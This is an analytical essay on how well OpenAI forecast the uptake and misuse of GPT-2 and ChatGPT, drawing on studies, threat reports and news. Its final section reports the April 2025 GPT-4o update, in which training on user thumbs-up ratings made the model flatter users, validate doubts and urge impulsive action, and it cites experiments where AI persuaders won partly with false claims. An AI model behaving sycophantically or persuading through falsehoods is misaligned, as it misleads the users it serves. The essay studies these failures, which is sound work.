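This is a good argument about what models can do, but it explains only part of OpenAI's two releases. GPT-2's partners measured its ability to write fake news within months, and the open question was whether anyone would bother to use it that way. ChatGPT's basic abilities had been available through OpenAI's API for almost a year. Ganguli and colleagues mention uptake only in passing, saying it may be impossible to predict which applications will flourish and which will fail. Anyone defending OpenAI's low guesses about ChatGPT on these grounds needs evidence about popularity.

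### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

The best evidence comes from a study of pop music, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). In it, Salganik, Dodds and Watts asked why experts so often fail to predict hits when hits are so much more successful than other songs. A band releases a song only once, so nobody can see whether it would have done as well with different early listeners. The researchers dealt with this by offering the same songs to several separate groups of listeners.

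The researchers built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers. Participants chose songs to listen to, rated them and could then download them. The site assigned some people at random to an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else went into one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with the same songs and no downloads.

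The researchers ran two versions. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the eight worlds showed them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

The researchers used the independent group's downloads to measure each song's quality, because that group could not copy anyone. In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, with popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less popular. The worlds also differed in which songs became hits. To measure this, the researchers compared each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds and averaged the differences. For example, a song with 2, 5 and 11 per cent of the downloads in three worlds (invented figures) would have differences of 3, 6 and 9 percentage points, so it would score 6.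 The average score was higher for the eight worlds than for random halves of the independent group, and it rose further when the site ranked the songs by popularity.

The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. More market research could not have removed this uncertainty, because the worlds already had identical songs and the same mix of people. Salganik and colleagues conjecture that experts fail to predict hits because people influence one another, not because the experts are incompetent. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, displayed the songs' popularity in reverse, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

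### What carries over to ChatGPT

ChatGPT also spread because people saw others using it. Screenshots filled Twitter, and then newspapers reported the craze. Salganik and colleagues expected such influences to be much stronger in real markets than on their website. Their experiment may also explain why OpenAI's trial with about 50 friends and relatives was a poor guide. Those testers could not see a million strangers enjoying ChatGPT, so they were more like the independent group than the public.

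But the songs on the fixed list competed for shares of an audience, while OpenAI's staff had to guess the audience's total size. The experiment did not test whether seeing other people's choices brings more people to the website, and it did not follow anyone for years. ChatGPT had a billion weekly users by September 2026, and they were probably not all still copying the people who posted screenshots in 2022. Luck and imitation explain the first week better than the later growth, for which people must also have found the product useful.

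Unpredictability is also a weaker excuse than it seems. Suppose an employee had given ChatGPT an 80 per cent chance of attracting 20,000 users, a 15 per cent chance of 200,000 and a 5 per cent chance of 5 million. Their best single guess would sensibly be 20,000. But the weighted average of the three outcomes is 16,000 + 30,000 + 250,000 = 296,000, and servers for 100,000 people would be too few one time in five. The harder an audience is to predict, the more reason there is to plan for a wide range. OpenAI's staff can be forgiven for guessing wrong in a betting pool, but those who called a million wildly optimistic were claiming to know more than they did.

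### Did outsiders judge better?

Outsiders should have forecast the effects no better than people at OpenAI if the effects were unknowable, but at least some outsiders should have done better if the problem was peculiar to insiders.

The academic critics of 2019 have a mixed record. They were mostly right that GPT-2 would not cause a wave of abuse, but many also thought the model unimportant, and Lipton expected others to match it much sooner than anyone publicly did. Being right about abuse also took little skill, because most releases pass without a disaster. A critic who calls every alarm exaggerated will usually be right, but will be badly wrong when a release does cause a disaster.

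Google knew the technology as well as OpenAI did. It had announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in 2021, but had not opened it to the general public when ChatGPT appeared. Its managers said they were cautious partly because of the risk to the company's reputation. They were right that a chatbot would make embarrassing mistakes, but they don't seem to have foreseen that the public would forgive those mistakes. Google hurried out its own chatbot, Bard, a few months after ChatGPT's success, which suggests it had not expected that success. But Google also had a profitable search engine to protect, so it could have held LaMDA back even if it expected a large audience.

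Professional forecasters have had trouble predicting even AI capabilities, which are easier to forecast than effects. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a panel to predict how well AI models would do on several tests. The panel expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to be about 13 per cent in mid-2022, and it was about 50. The panel had no stake in any laboratory and no inside knowledge that could have misled it. But it was forecasting test scores, so we can infer little from its error about how well a panel would have predicted ChatGPT's users. Outsiders could hardly have made that forecast, since OpenAI had not told them the product was coming.

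*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison, about harm instead of popularity. It compares the risks that developers describe, the risks that researchers describe, and harms that have happened. The developers' risks come from model cards, the descriptions that people post alongside models on the website Hugging Face. The researchers' risks come from a collection of 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks, and the actual harms come from 869 incidents that volunteers had collected from press reports.

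Developers mostly wrote about technical problems such as bias and the limits of the model, which accounted for over half the harms in the incidents. Researchers wrote more about governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together made up less than 15 per cent. On this measure the developers did better. But the largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, and both groups gave these too little attention. Rao and colleagues think this is because such harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

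The comparison may make researchers' worries look more fanciful than they are, because journalists report a fraud more readily than a slow change in society. It also doesn't test whether developers foresaw the effects of their own models, because the incidents mostly involve different systems from the ones on the model cards. Even so, it reflects fairly well on OpenAI, which in 2019 worried most about deception and abuse, the kind of harm that other developers tend to leave out.

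The public and the people who build AI disagree about its effects. In the survey reported in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 83 per cent of the public thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46 per cent of practitioners. The gap doesn't show which group is the better judge.

No group of outsiders appears to have foreseen both outcomes. This somewhat supports the view that the effects were hard to forecast, and it is evidence against blaming the misjudgments entirely on OpenAI's inside knowledge.

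### How hard researchers look

Failure to foresee an effect is good evidence that it was unforeseeable only if people tried to foresee it, and several studies suggest that AI researchers seldom try very hard.

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its possible good and bad effects on society. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 statements from the published papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10 per cent of papers effectively opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". In theoretical subjects, where the conference allowed opting out, about a quarter did. The statements used positive words more often than negative ones. The longest by far, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. OpenAI's staff were not treating the exercise as a formality,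 though a long statement is not necessarily an accurate forecast.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) tallies the subjects covered in 300 broader impact statements.

| Subject | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Privacy | 19.3% |
| Environment | 10% |
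| Jobs and work | 6.3% |
| Media and misinformation | 6% |

Jobs and misinformation, two of the main public worries about chatbots, are at the bottom of this table, partly because most of the papers had nothing to do with generating text. Some researchers made a brief version of the argument for unpredictability, writing that the consequences depended on how other people used their work and were therefore difficult to discuss.

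Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, were less sympathetic to this response. They borrowed the phrase "failures of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for visions of the future too limited to include what actually happens. In 35 early versions of NeurIPS papers, they found researchers blaming possible harm on bad users or careless engineers, treating a technical advance as a benefit in itself, and writing the statement like a sales pitch. They praised researchers who admitted uncertainty, but warned that this too could be a pitfall. Most consequences can't be known in advance, but saying so can become an excuse for not thinking about the likely ones.

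Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) found something similar when they interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities for *That's important, but*. Eighteen described unintended consequences of their own research. All 20 thought it important to consider such consequences, but none did so proactively. They mostly waited until a form required it or something had gone wrong. They blamed a lack of methods and the pressure to publish quickly. Several also assumed that their work was too obscure to be misused. One said that anyone faking news on a large scale "probably wouldn't even have used our model".

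Another researcher had an experience very like OpenAI's. The researcher's team put a prototype online, and the public sent it more than a million inputs designed to trip it up. The team spent nights fixing it and answering critics on Twitter. "[W]e didn't expect a lot of people would just play with a demo", the researcher explained, because people don't usually play with research prototypes. Like Brockman's guess, this one was reasonable given past cases but turned out to be wrong in the same way.

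Do and colleagues also distinguish unintended consequences, which nobody wanted, from unanticipated ones, which nobody expected. A developer may foresee an effect without intending it, so calling every bad result "unintended" can make a foreseeable one sound like an accident.

More recent work suggests that asking researchers to write about consequences still changes little. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) calls these statements underused and often ineffective. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) followed papers that received an ethical objection at ICLR, another large conference, and were then rejected or withdrawn. They found 446 that later reappeared in public. The researchers had made no visible change in response to the objection in 217 of these, had mainly changed the wording in 153, and had changed their methods or procedures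 in only 76, or 17 per cent. The count leaves out anyone who dropped a project because of the objection, and some objections may have been mistaken.

*RiskLens* (2026) describes several programs that prompt designers to think about harm, including Farsight, which shows designers reports of past incidents that resemble the application they are building. Such tools may well make people think of more risks, but none of these studies of researchers measured whether people can tell which risks will come true.

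The research therefore shows a lack of effort more clearly than a lack of foresight. OpenAI in 2019 is an exception, because its staff spent months working with outside partners to forecast misuse of GPT-2 and still expected ordinary abusers to cause trouble sooner than they did. That is better evidence that misuse is hard to forecast than two-word impact statements are. There is no sign that anybody at OpenAI made a comparable effort to forecast ChatGPT's uptake.

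### Why it all looks obvious now

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. He had people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. He told one group nothing about how the war ended, and told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened. Readers who were told an outcome tended to rate it as more likely than the first group did, even when it was false. The bias remained when he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result.

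Hindsight bias is closely related to the curse of knowledge, except that the people who know too much are those judging the developer. The music experiment shows how it can arise in a market. In each of the eight worlds, listeners seemed to agree about which songs were good, so a critic could have explained convincingly why the top song had won, even though a different song had won in another world.

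One way to check for hindsight bias is to imagine the opposite result. If ChatGPT had failed, writers would now explain that chatbots had disappointed people for years, that OpenAI had to pay its testers, and that Meta had just withdrawn Galactica after three days. All of that was true in November 2022. If a wave of machine-written propaganda had followed GPT-2, the Cornell and Middlebury studies would now look like warnings that OpenAI had recklessly ignored. Some explanations of the two cases may still be sound, but anyone who finds ChatGPT's success obvious should be able to cite evidence other than the success itself.

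### Releasing in order to find out

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment is that a developer that can't forecast the effects of a release can still watch what happens and adjust. The company does not assume it can predict every future problem from theory, and it thinks laboratory tests have to be combined with experience of real use. On this view, OpenAI writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It calls the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test", because people who expected sudden progress saw a setback for safety, while people who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn.

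The best argument for iterative deployment rests on the dilemma of control, which David Collingridge described in 1982 and Boyarskaya and colleagues quote. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee what needs changing. By the time they can, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. Iterative deployment is meant to escape the dilemma by gathering real evidence while change is still easy. If the effects depend on other people's choices, a developer who keeps a system in the laboratory indefinitely will never see those choices. Schools, newspapers and lawmakers also adjust more easily to a series of modest systems than to one very powerful system that a company has perfected in private.

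Trager pointed out that this works best if each step is small, and told Nolan he was not convinced that one system would have much the same impact as the next. Ganguli and colleagues collected results that support him. As models grew from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, loss fell smoothly while accuracy at addition rose from 8 per cent to 80 per cent. A company that tracked only average loss could wrongly think it was taking a small step.

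A further difficulty is that a release can affect the public greatly even if the model is little changed. ChatGPT's abilities were close to those of models OpenAI had already released, which is the kind of gradual change that iterative deployment recommends. But the number of people using such a model rose enormously within weeks. To keep the change gradual for the public, a company would have to limit the model's abilities and also its number of users, for instance with a waiting list.

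Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns about dangers from AI, objected to developers learning from releases at the public's risk. He told Nolan that gradual releases could expose the world to harmful abilities before developers had dealt with them, and called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". He said no other industry would be allowed to do this. It is hard to judge whether the approach is reckless without knowing how likely and how serious the harm is. But he is right that many of the people affected never agreed to take part. For example, a teacher might have had to rewrite a term's homework because of ChatGPT without ever having used it.

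OpenAI could reply that keeping a model private has drawbacks too, and that someone will eventually be the first to encounter its faults. That supports starting with a small group of informed volunteers more than it supports starting with everyone. Nolan noted that the post does not mention staged deployment, in which a company studies how a small group uses a model before giving it to more people, although OpenAI does say that it might restrict risky models to trusted users. A small trial can reveal a model's faults, but ChatGPT's testing by friends and relatives showed that it is a poor way to find out what happens when everyone can see everyone else using the model.

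The policy also relies on the developer being able to correct its mistakes. A company that hosts a model can quickly change it or switch it off, but it can't take back what competitors have learned from seeing it. According to Ganguli and colleagues, companies in several countries announced a burst of models on a similar scale to GPT-3 about a year after OpenAI announced it.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't even withdraw the model. It can learn from watching people misuse it, but can apply the lesson only to the next model. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem when it says that anyone thinking of sharing the weights of increasingly capable models should first consider how a malicious person could modify them, including by further training. Before publishing, then, the developer has to forecast what strangers will do with the model, and iterative deployment was supposed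 to make such forecasts less necessary.

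## Which of OpenAI's 2019 predictions came true

Checking OpenAI's predictions is one way to tell whether it was wrong about GPT-2 or just early. In its February 2019 announcement, OpenAI named eight things people might do with systems like GPT-2. The four beneficial uses were writing assistants, more capable dialogue agents, unsupervised translation, and better speech recognition. The other four were malicious uses, namely misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money).

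All eight of OpenAI's 2019 predictions seem to have come true, but this is limited evidence of foresight. The list gave no dates, probabilities or amounts, so a single spammer would be enough to fulfill the spam prediction. Most of the predictions also described fairly obvious uses for a program that writes text.

Clark, who helped write the list, assessed it in June 2024. He concluded that everything on it had happened, but mostly much later than OpenAI had expected and with far better systems than GPT-2. He also judged that the effects had so far been less significant than expected. But he wrote before most of the evidence in the table existed.

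| Prediction | When it clearly happened | Kind of model | Evidence that it happened | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing assistants | 2019 | GPT-2, then GPT-3 and later | Strong | OpenAI's own account of higher productivity |
| Dialogue agents | 2019 as experiments, 2022 for the public | GPT-2, then GPT-3.5 and later | Strong | Very large audience |
| Unsupervised translation | By 2024 | ChatGPT's models | Good for translation, doubtful for "unsupervised" | Little measurement |
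| Speech recognition | By 2024 | Not stated | Weak | None |
| Misleading news | By 2024 | ChatGPT's models | Strong | Real outlets published it; effect on readers unknown |
| Impersonation | By 2025 | ChatGPT's models | Strong | Probable victims, unverified losses |
| Faked social media posts | By 2024 | ChatGPT's models | Strong | Mostly small audiences |
| Spam and phishing | 2020 to 2022 for spam | GPT-3, later GPT-4o mini | Strong for spam, fair for phishing | Large volume, unknown losses |

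### The four benefits

GPT-2 was already good enough for writing assistants. By November 2019, according to Solaiman and colleagues, Grammarly had published research on correcting grammar with GPT-2, and Hugging Face had built a web page that would continue a writer's text on request. A former OpenAI intern had made Deep TabNine, which suggested code to programmers. Better models made such tools more useful. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which reviews its first two years of offering models through an API, reports "massive productivity improvements" in tasks such as copywriting and summarising. However, OpenAI gave no figures and was describing its own product.

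People built chatbots on GPT-2 in 2019, but dialogue agents became important only with ChatGPT. OpenAI listed them in four words in its 2019 post, between writing assistants and translation, and did not suggest that this use would matter more than the others.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains some of the best evidence about translation. It describes a fraud, probably run from Cambodia, whose operators used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their victims. They probably would not have kept doing so if the translations had been nonsense. It is less clear that this counts as "unsupervised" translation, in which a program learns without being given sentences paired with their translations, because the web pages used to train later models probably included many existing translations.

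The evidence on speech recognition is much thinner. Clark included it when he said that everything had happened, but gave no example. A language model can help a speech recognition system choose between phrases that sound alike, such as "recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach". That is a good reason to expect the prediction to come true, but it doesn't show how much language models have improved the systems people use.

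### Attempts at misuse

OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse of its models in February 2024. By October 2025 it had stopped and described more than 40 networks of users who had broken its rules, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). This figure includes only attempts that OpenAI caught on its own models, and it is weak evidence of how much harm they did. One user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, for example, described operations that ran other models, mostly Chinese ones, on local computers.

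Spam was the first of OpenAI's 2019 predictions to come true. In its 2022 review, OpenAI said it had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3, some of whom were promoting dubious medical products. OpenAI had worried more about political propaganda than spam and had set up its monitoring accordingly. It had also limited the length of GPT-3's output because it expected propagandists to want long articles. A trial then showed that the limits made little difference to how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting misleading material might be the bigger risk.

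Long articles did eventually appear. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes accounts from Iran that used ChatGPT to write articles about the American and British elections for five websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes a later Iranian operation that invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen real publications between July 2025 and October 2026. According to Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda*, the operators gave ChatGPT drafts in English, had it adapt them to each publication's requirements, and used it to write the emails to editors.

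The articles were convincing even to professionals. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the copy "looked and felt and read authentic" (quoted in Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Mediafax's *Dezinformare cu ajutorul ChatGPT*, citing NBC News, reports that the British publication Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers before removing their pages.

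Other propagandists still find it easier to copy articles than to generate them. In 2026 OpenAI banned Russian users who were using ChatGPT to write comments promoting a supposed community of experts called the International Burke Institute. They had not used it to write the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 of these and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere online, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. One of the listed authors did not know the site was using her name until Fortune (2026) contacted her, and others had died before the institute existed. People can fake news and steal identities without a language model, so not every new case of either is evidence for OpenAI's predictions.

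Some impersonators rely on a language model. One group of Cambodian fraudsters targeted people who had already lost money to a scam and offered to recover it for a fee. They used ChatGPT to invent law firms, pose as real lawyers and produce a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. They also ran a website that imitated the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime.

Most of the evidence on phishing concerns preparation. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning Chinese-language accounts that had asked for help with phishing. A few months later it described a group, probably in China, that had drafted flattering emails offering American officials paid consulting work. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had sent them.

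### How much of it there is

AkiraBot is the clearest example of language models increasing the volume of abuse. This program advertised shady search-optimisation services by posting messages on about 80,000 websites. It wrote the messages with GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. OODA Loop reports that each message was unique, so a filter that looks for repeated text would have caught none of them. Zelikman had feared something like this in 2019. The activity went unnoticed for four months, and OpenAI closed the account only after an outside security company reported it.

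Fake political accounts are also numerous. In autumn 2026, Cyabra, a social media monitoring company, examined about 274,000 posts on six American election campaigns, and UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* summarises its findings. About one post in nine showed signs of coming from a fake or coordinated account. One account in Kansas had posted nearly 11,000 messages since April. These figures don't measure machine-written text, because Cyabra said real people were running some of the fake profiles.

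Few people saw the posts, either. Fake accounts received only 0.2 per cent of views on X. That is far below Cyabra's figure of one post in nine, though the two numbers are not strictly comparable because Cyabra's also covers Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps propagandists write more and translate better, but does not help them put their work in front of people in a way that seems credible. OpenAI later saw an example in a Russian network's posts. Some drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, apparently because some of the accounts posting them were much more popular.

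### Effects on victims and voters

OpenAI rates influence operations on a six-point scale that measures how far they spread. According to The Decoder, none of the operations in OpenAI's first report on them, in 2024, scored above 2. In February 2026 OpenAI gave two operations a low 4 because real news websites had published some of their articles. That October it gave the Iranian operation with the invented journalists a 4 and a Russian one a 5, its highest rating so far.

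These scores do not show that AI propaganda is growing more powerful, because the Russian score is for the whole operation, including the parts that had nothing to do with AI. The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their own superiors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that their main front was a fake research centre in Latin America, and that much of what it published was original research by local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

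One of the Russian hoaxes had a traceable political effect. The operators posed as a regional education authority in Peru and got schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles hate because his movement killed Poles and Jews. The Polish press covered one of the events, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed barring Bandera's supporters from Poland. This is the sort of harm OpenAI imagined in 2019, but it is unclear how much a language model contributed.

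Fraud has more obvious victims. In another scheme that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, social media advertisements led Indonesian men to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Human staff using ChatGPT then took over and pressed the men to pay for a series of invented "tasks". OpenAI thought the scheme was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested that the scheme took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this.

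Romance scams are much older than AI, and OpenAI notes that swindlers were using letters and telegrams in the nineteenth century. To measure the effect of language models, one would have to know how much the same gang would have stolen without them, which the threat reports can't show.

Experiments can isolate a model's effect, and the best recent ones suggest it can be large. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a political statement, on a scale of 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation with an AI model or a human who tried to persuade them, and answered again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and could win up to £1,000.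 They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

The AI models seem to have won by saying more, writing 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted its effect, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

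The effect mostly wore off. When the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. In a separate experiment, an AI model raised charitable donations over a control group's by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

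The two points were on a scale of agreement, so they can't be read as two points of the vote, which could matter in a close election. Participants were also paid, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A propagandist would struggle to hold a voter's attention for that long. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments closer to politics, in which AI agents persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, mostly by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Those were also controlled studies, and no one has shown that covert AI text changed the result of an election.

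GPT-2 could not have done any of this. It could not hold a sensible conversation, and its news stories barely changed readers' views in the experiment by Kreps and her colleagues. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the persuasive power of dialogue agents, and OpenAI had listed such agents among the benefits in its 2019 predictions.

### What OpenAI left out

Clark thinks that filling the internet with low-grade text to make money was probably the most disruptive use of language models by 2024, and OpenAI had not listed it. The pages are cheap to produce and earn money from advertising, and the people who publish them are usually not trying to deceive or abuse anyone. OpenAI had sorted its eight uses into beneficial and malicious ones, and commercial writing of this kind does not fit well in either group. By 2022 OpenAI had noticed the difficulty, and wrote that fully automated copywriting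 could be good for the people who sell it but bad for everyone else's sources of information.

OpenAI's 2019 predictions also left out schoolwork. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3, quoted in DevPath's *Navigating Risks*, added "fraudulent academic essay writing" to the possible misuses. OpenAI therefore foresaw this kind of cheating more than two years before schools began banning ChatGPT, although it did not say how many students would cheat.

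The list did not mention jobs either. In its 2022 review, OpenAI said its models might already be having a significant effect on employment. It knew of cases where they had helped displace or create jobs, but said it did not understand the net effect. OpenAI still could not tell after nearly two years of watching paying customers, so it could hardly have forecast the size of the effect in 2019.

OpenAI also said nothing about people becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. It had little reason to with GPT-2. By the time of ChatGPT there was a hint of it, because two early testers talked to the chatbot for most of their waking hours, though they may have been working. The Cambodian scammers evidently thought attachment was possible, because they had a chatbot begin the flirting.

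OpenAI partly predicted the use of AI in campaign advertising. In the 2026 midterm elections, American campaigns and their supporters spent more than $137 million on 220 adverts made at least partly with AI, compared with less than $50,000 for the whole 2024 election cycle, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). The best-known examples are fake pictures and videos, and OpenAI had warned in 2019 that fake images and text might be used together. But that warning was about covert groups, and many of these adverts came openly from political parties and their allies.

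OpenAI hedged its list of malicious uses by adding "other applications we can't yet anticipate." That was honest, but it doesn't count as a correct prediction, because nothing that happened later could have proved it wrong. Almost any later use would fit the clause, including using AI to find software flaws.

### Early, and vague about size

People did use language models for all four kinds of abuse that OpenAI predicted, so the critics who thought the idea far-fetched were wrong.

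OpenAI misjudged the timing. It withheld GPT-2 as though abuse might come within months, but the earliest well-documented case, the GPT-3 spam, came at least a year later. Detailed evidence of propaganda dates from 2024, five years after the announcement. OpenAI only began its regular reports that year, so some of the propaganda may have started earlier and gone unreported.

OpenAI foresaw both harmful uses of its technology and dialogue agents, but it misjudged how many people would take up each. It never said how large it expected these effects to be, so its predictions can't be graded strictly on size. But Clark's recollection that the staff expected something more significant suggests that they overestimated the harm, at least for the first five years. They greatly underestimated the audience for dialogue agents.

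Clark has a good explanation for the error about misuse. He says he and his colleagues asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do, meaning a group with the same skills and money but bad intentions. Very few such groups exist. Most abusers needed something much easier to use than GPT-2, and they got it when companies put better models behind simple websites. The threat reports support this. For example, a user who wanted software for swapping faces in live video told ChatGPT he was a novice and asked for simple instructions.

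The effects that OpenAI's predictions omitted are harder to blame on anyone. Most of them involve ordinary people using a model for its intended purpose, and they grew because so many people did so. Someone looking for criminal uses would probably have missed them.

### Why later harm does not vindicate the delay

The people behind the frauds and fake journalists of 2026 used models that were much stronger than GPT-2 and that OpenAI had itself made available, so the harm they did doesn't prove that OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2. If that harm counts against any release, it counts against the release of those stronger models, and one would then have to weigh it against everything useful that people have done with them.

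Nobody can test whether the delay helped, because that would require comparing what happened with a 2019 in which OpenAI published the full model in February. Salganik and colleagues could make this kind of comparison in their experiment because they gave the same songs to eight separate groups of listeners.

The closest evidence of what an earlier release would have done comes from after November 2019, when anyone could download the full GPT-2 model. Most of the misuse Clark describes involved far better systems, which suggests that spammers and propagandists would not have done much with GPT-2 nine months earlier either. The comparison is imperfect because by November the public had heard months of warnings and OpenAI had published a detector. Some misuse could also have gone unnoticed.

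Clark suspects the delay may even have backfired. He thinks fewer people would have built copies of GPT-2 if OpenAI had published it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong. Some people may have built copies for that reason, but the students at Brown gave other reasons for publishing theirs, and the makers of Grover were cautious about releasing their own model. The number of copies also wouldn't have mattered much if everyone could have downloaded the original.

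The delay could not have lasted long anyway. Clark estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 five years later. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, puts the later cost at around $20. A spammer could have afforded to train a similar model at either of the later prices.

More recently, ChatGPT refused to help the user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. He later had it edit his status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. But his organisation had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and could easily do without ChatGPT. An amateur in 2019 had fewer alternatives, and OpenAI can't know whether any amateurs would have misused the full GPT-2 model if it had been available from the start.

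## Whether tests before release improve developers' judgement

In 2019 OpenAI announced its fears about GPT-2 and tested most of them only afterwards. Developers now do far more testing before a release. By 2025 OpenAI was running several kinds of checks on even routine changes to ChatGPT. In 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute measured how far a model not yet available to the public could get in a simulated attack on a company's network. If developers misjudged GPT-2 and ChatGPT mainly because they lacked evidence, they should judge releases better now.

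### The update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring an older version.

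The flattery came from how OpenAI had tuned the model. During training, several scoring systems called reward signals rate the model's replies, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of the replies that score well. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes click thumbs-up because a reply agrees with them. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI thinks that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

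The table shows the update's results in OpenAI's checks. Some of them come from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
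| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test | Ratings and habits of a small number of real users who received the new version | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Spot checks | Impressions of experienced staff who talked with the model | Some thought it felt slightly off |

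None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made their work part of its pre-launch review. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one too.

OpenAI and some of its employees disagree about how clear the staff's warnings were. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some of them were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the Times that the team had found the model too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss this. If they are right, OpenAI had found the problem before the launch and given it too little weight. In both accounts, managers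 launched the update because the trial users liked it, a decision OpenAI now describes as "the wrong call".

Ignoring the testers' doubts was an easy mistake to make, since the managers had to weigh good numbers against a few colleagues' impressions. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If such false alarms were common, ignoring the doubts this time would be easier to excuse.

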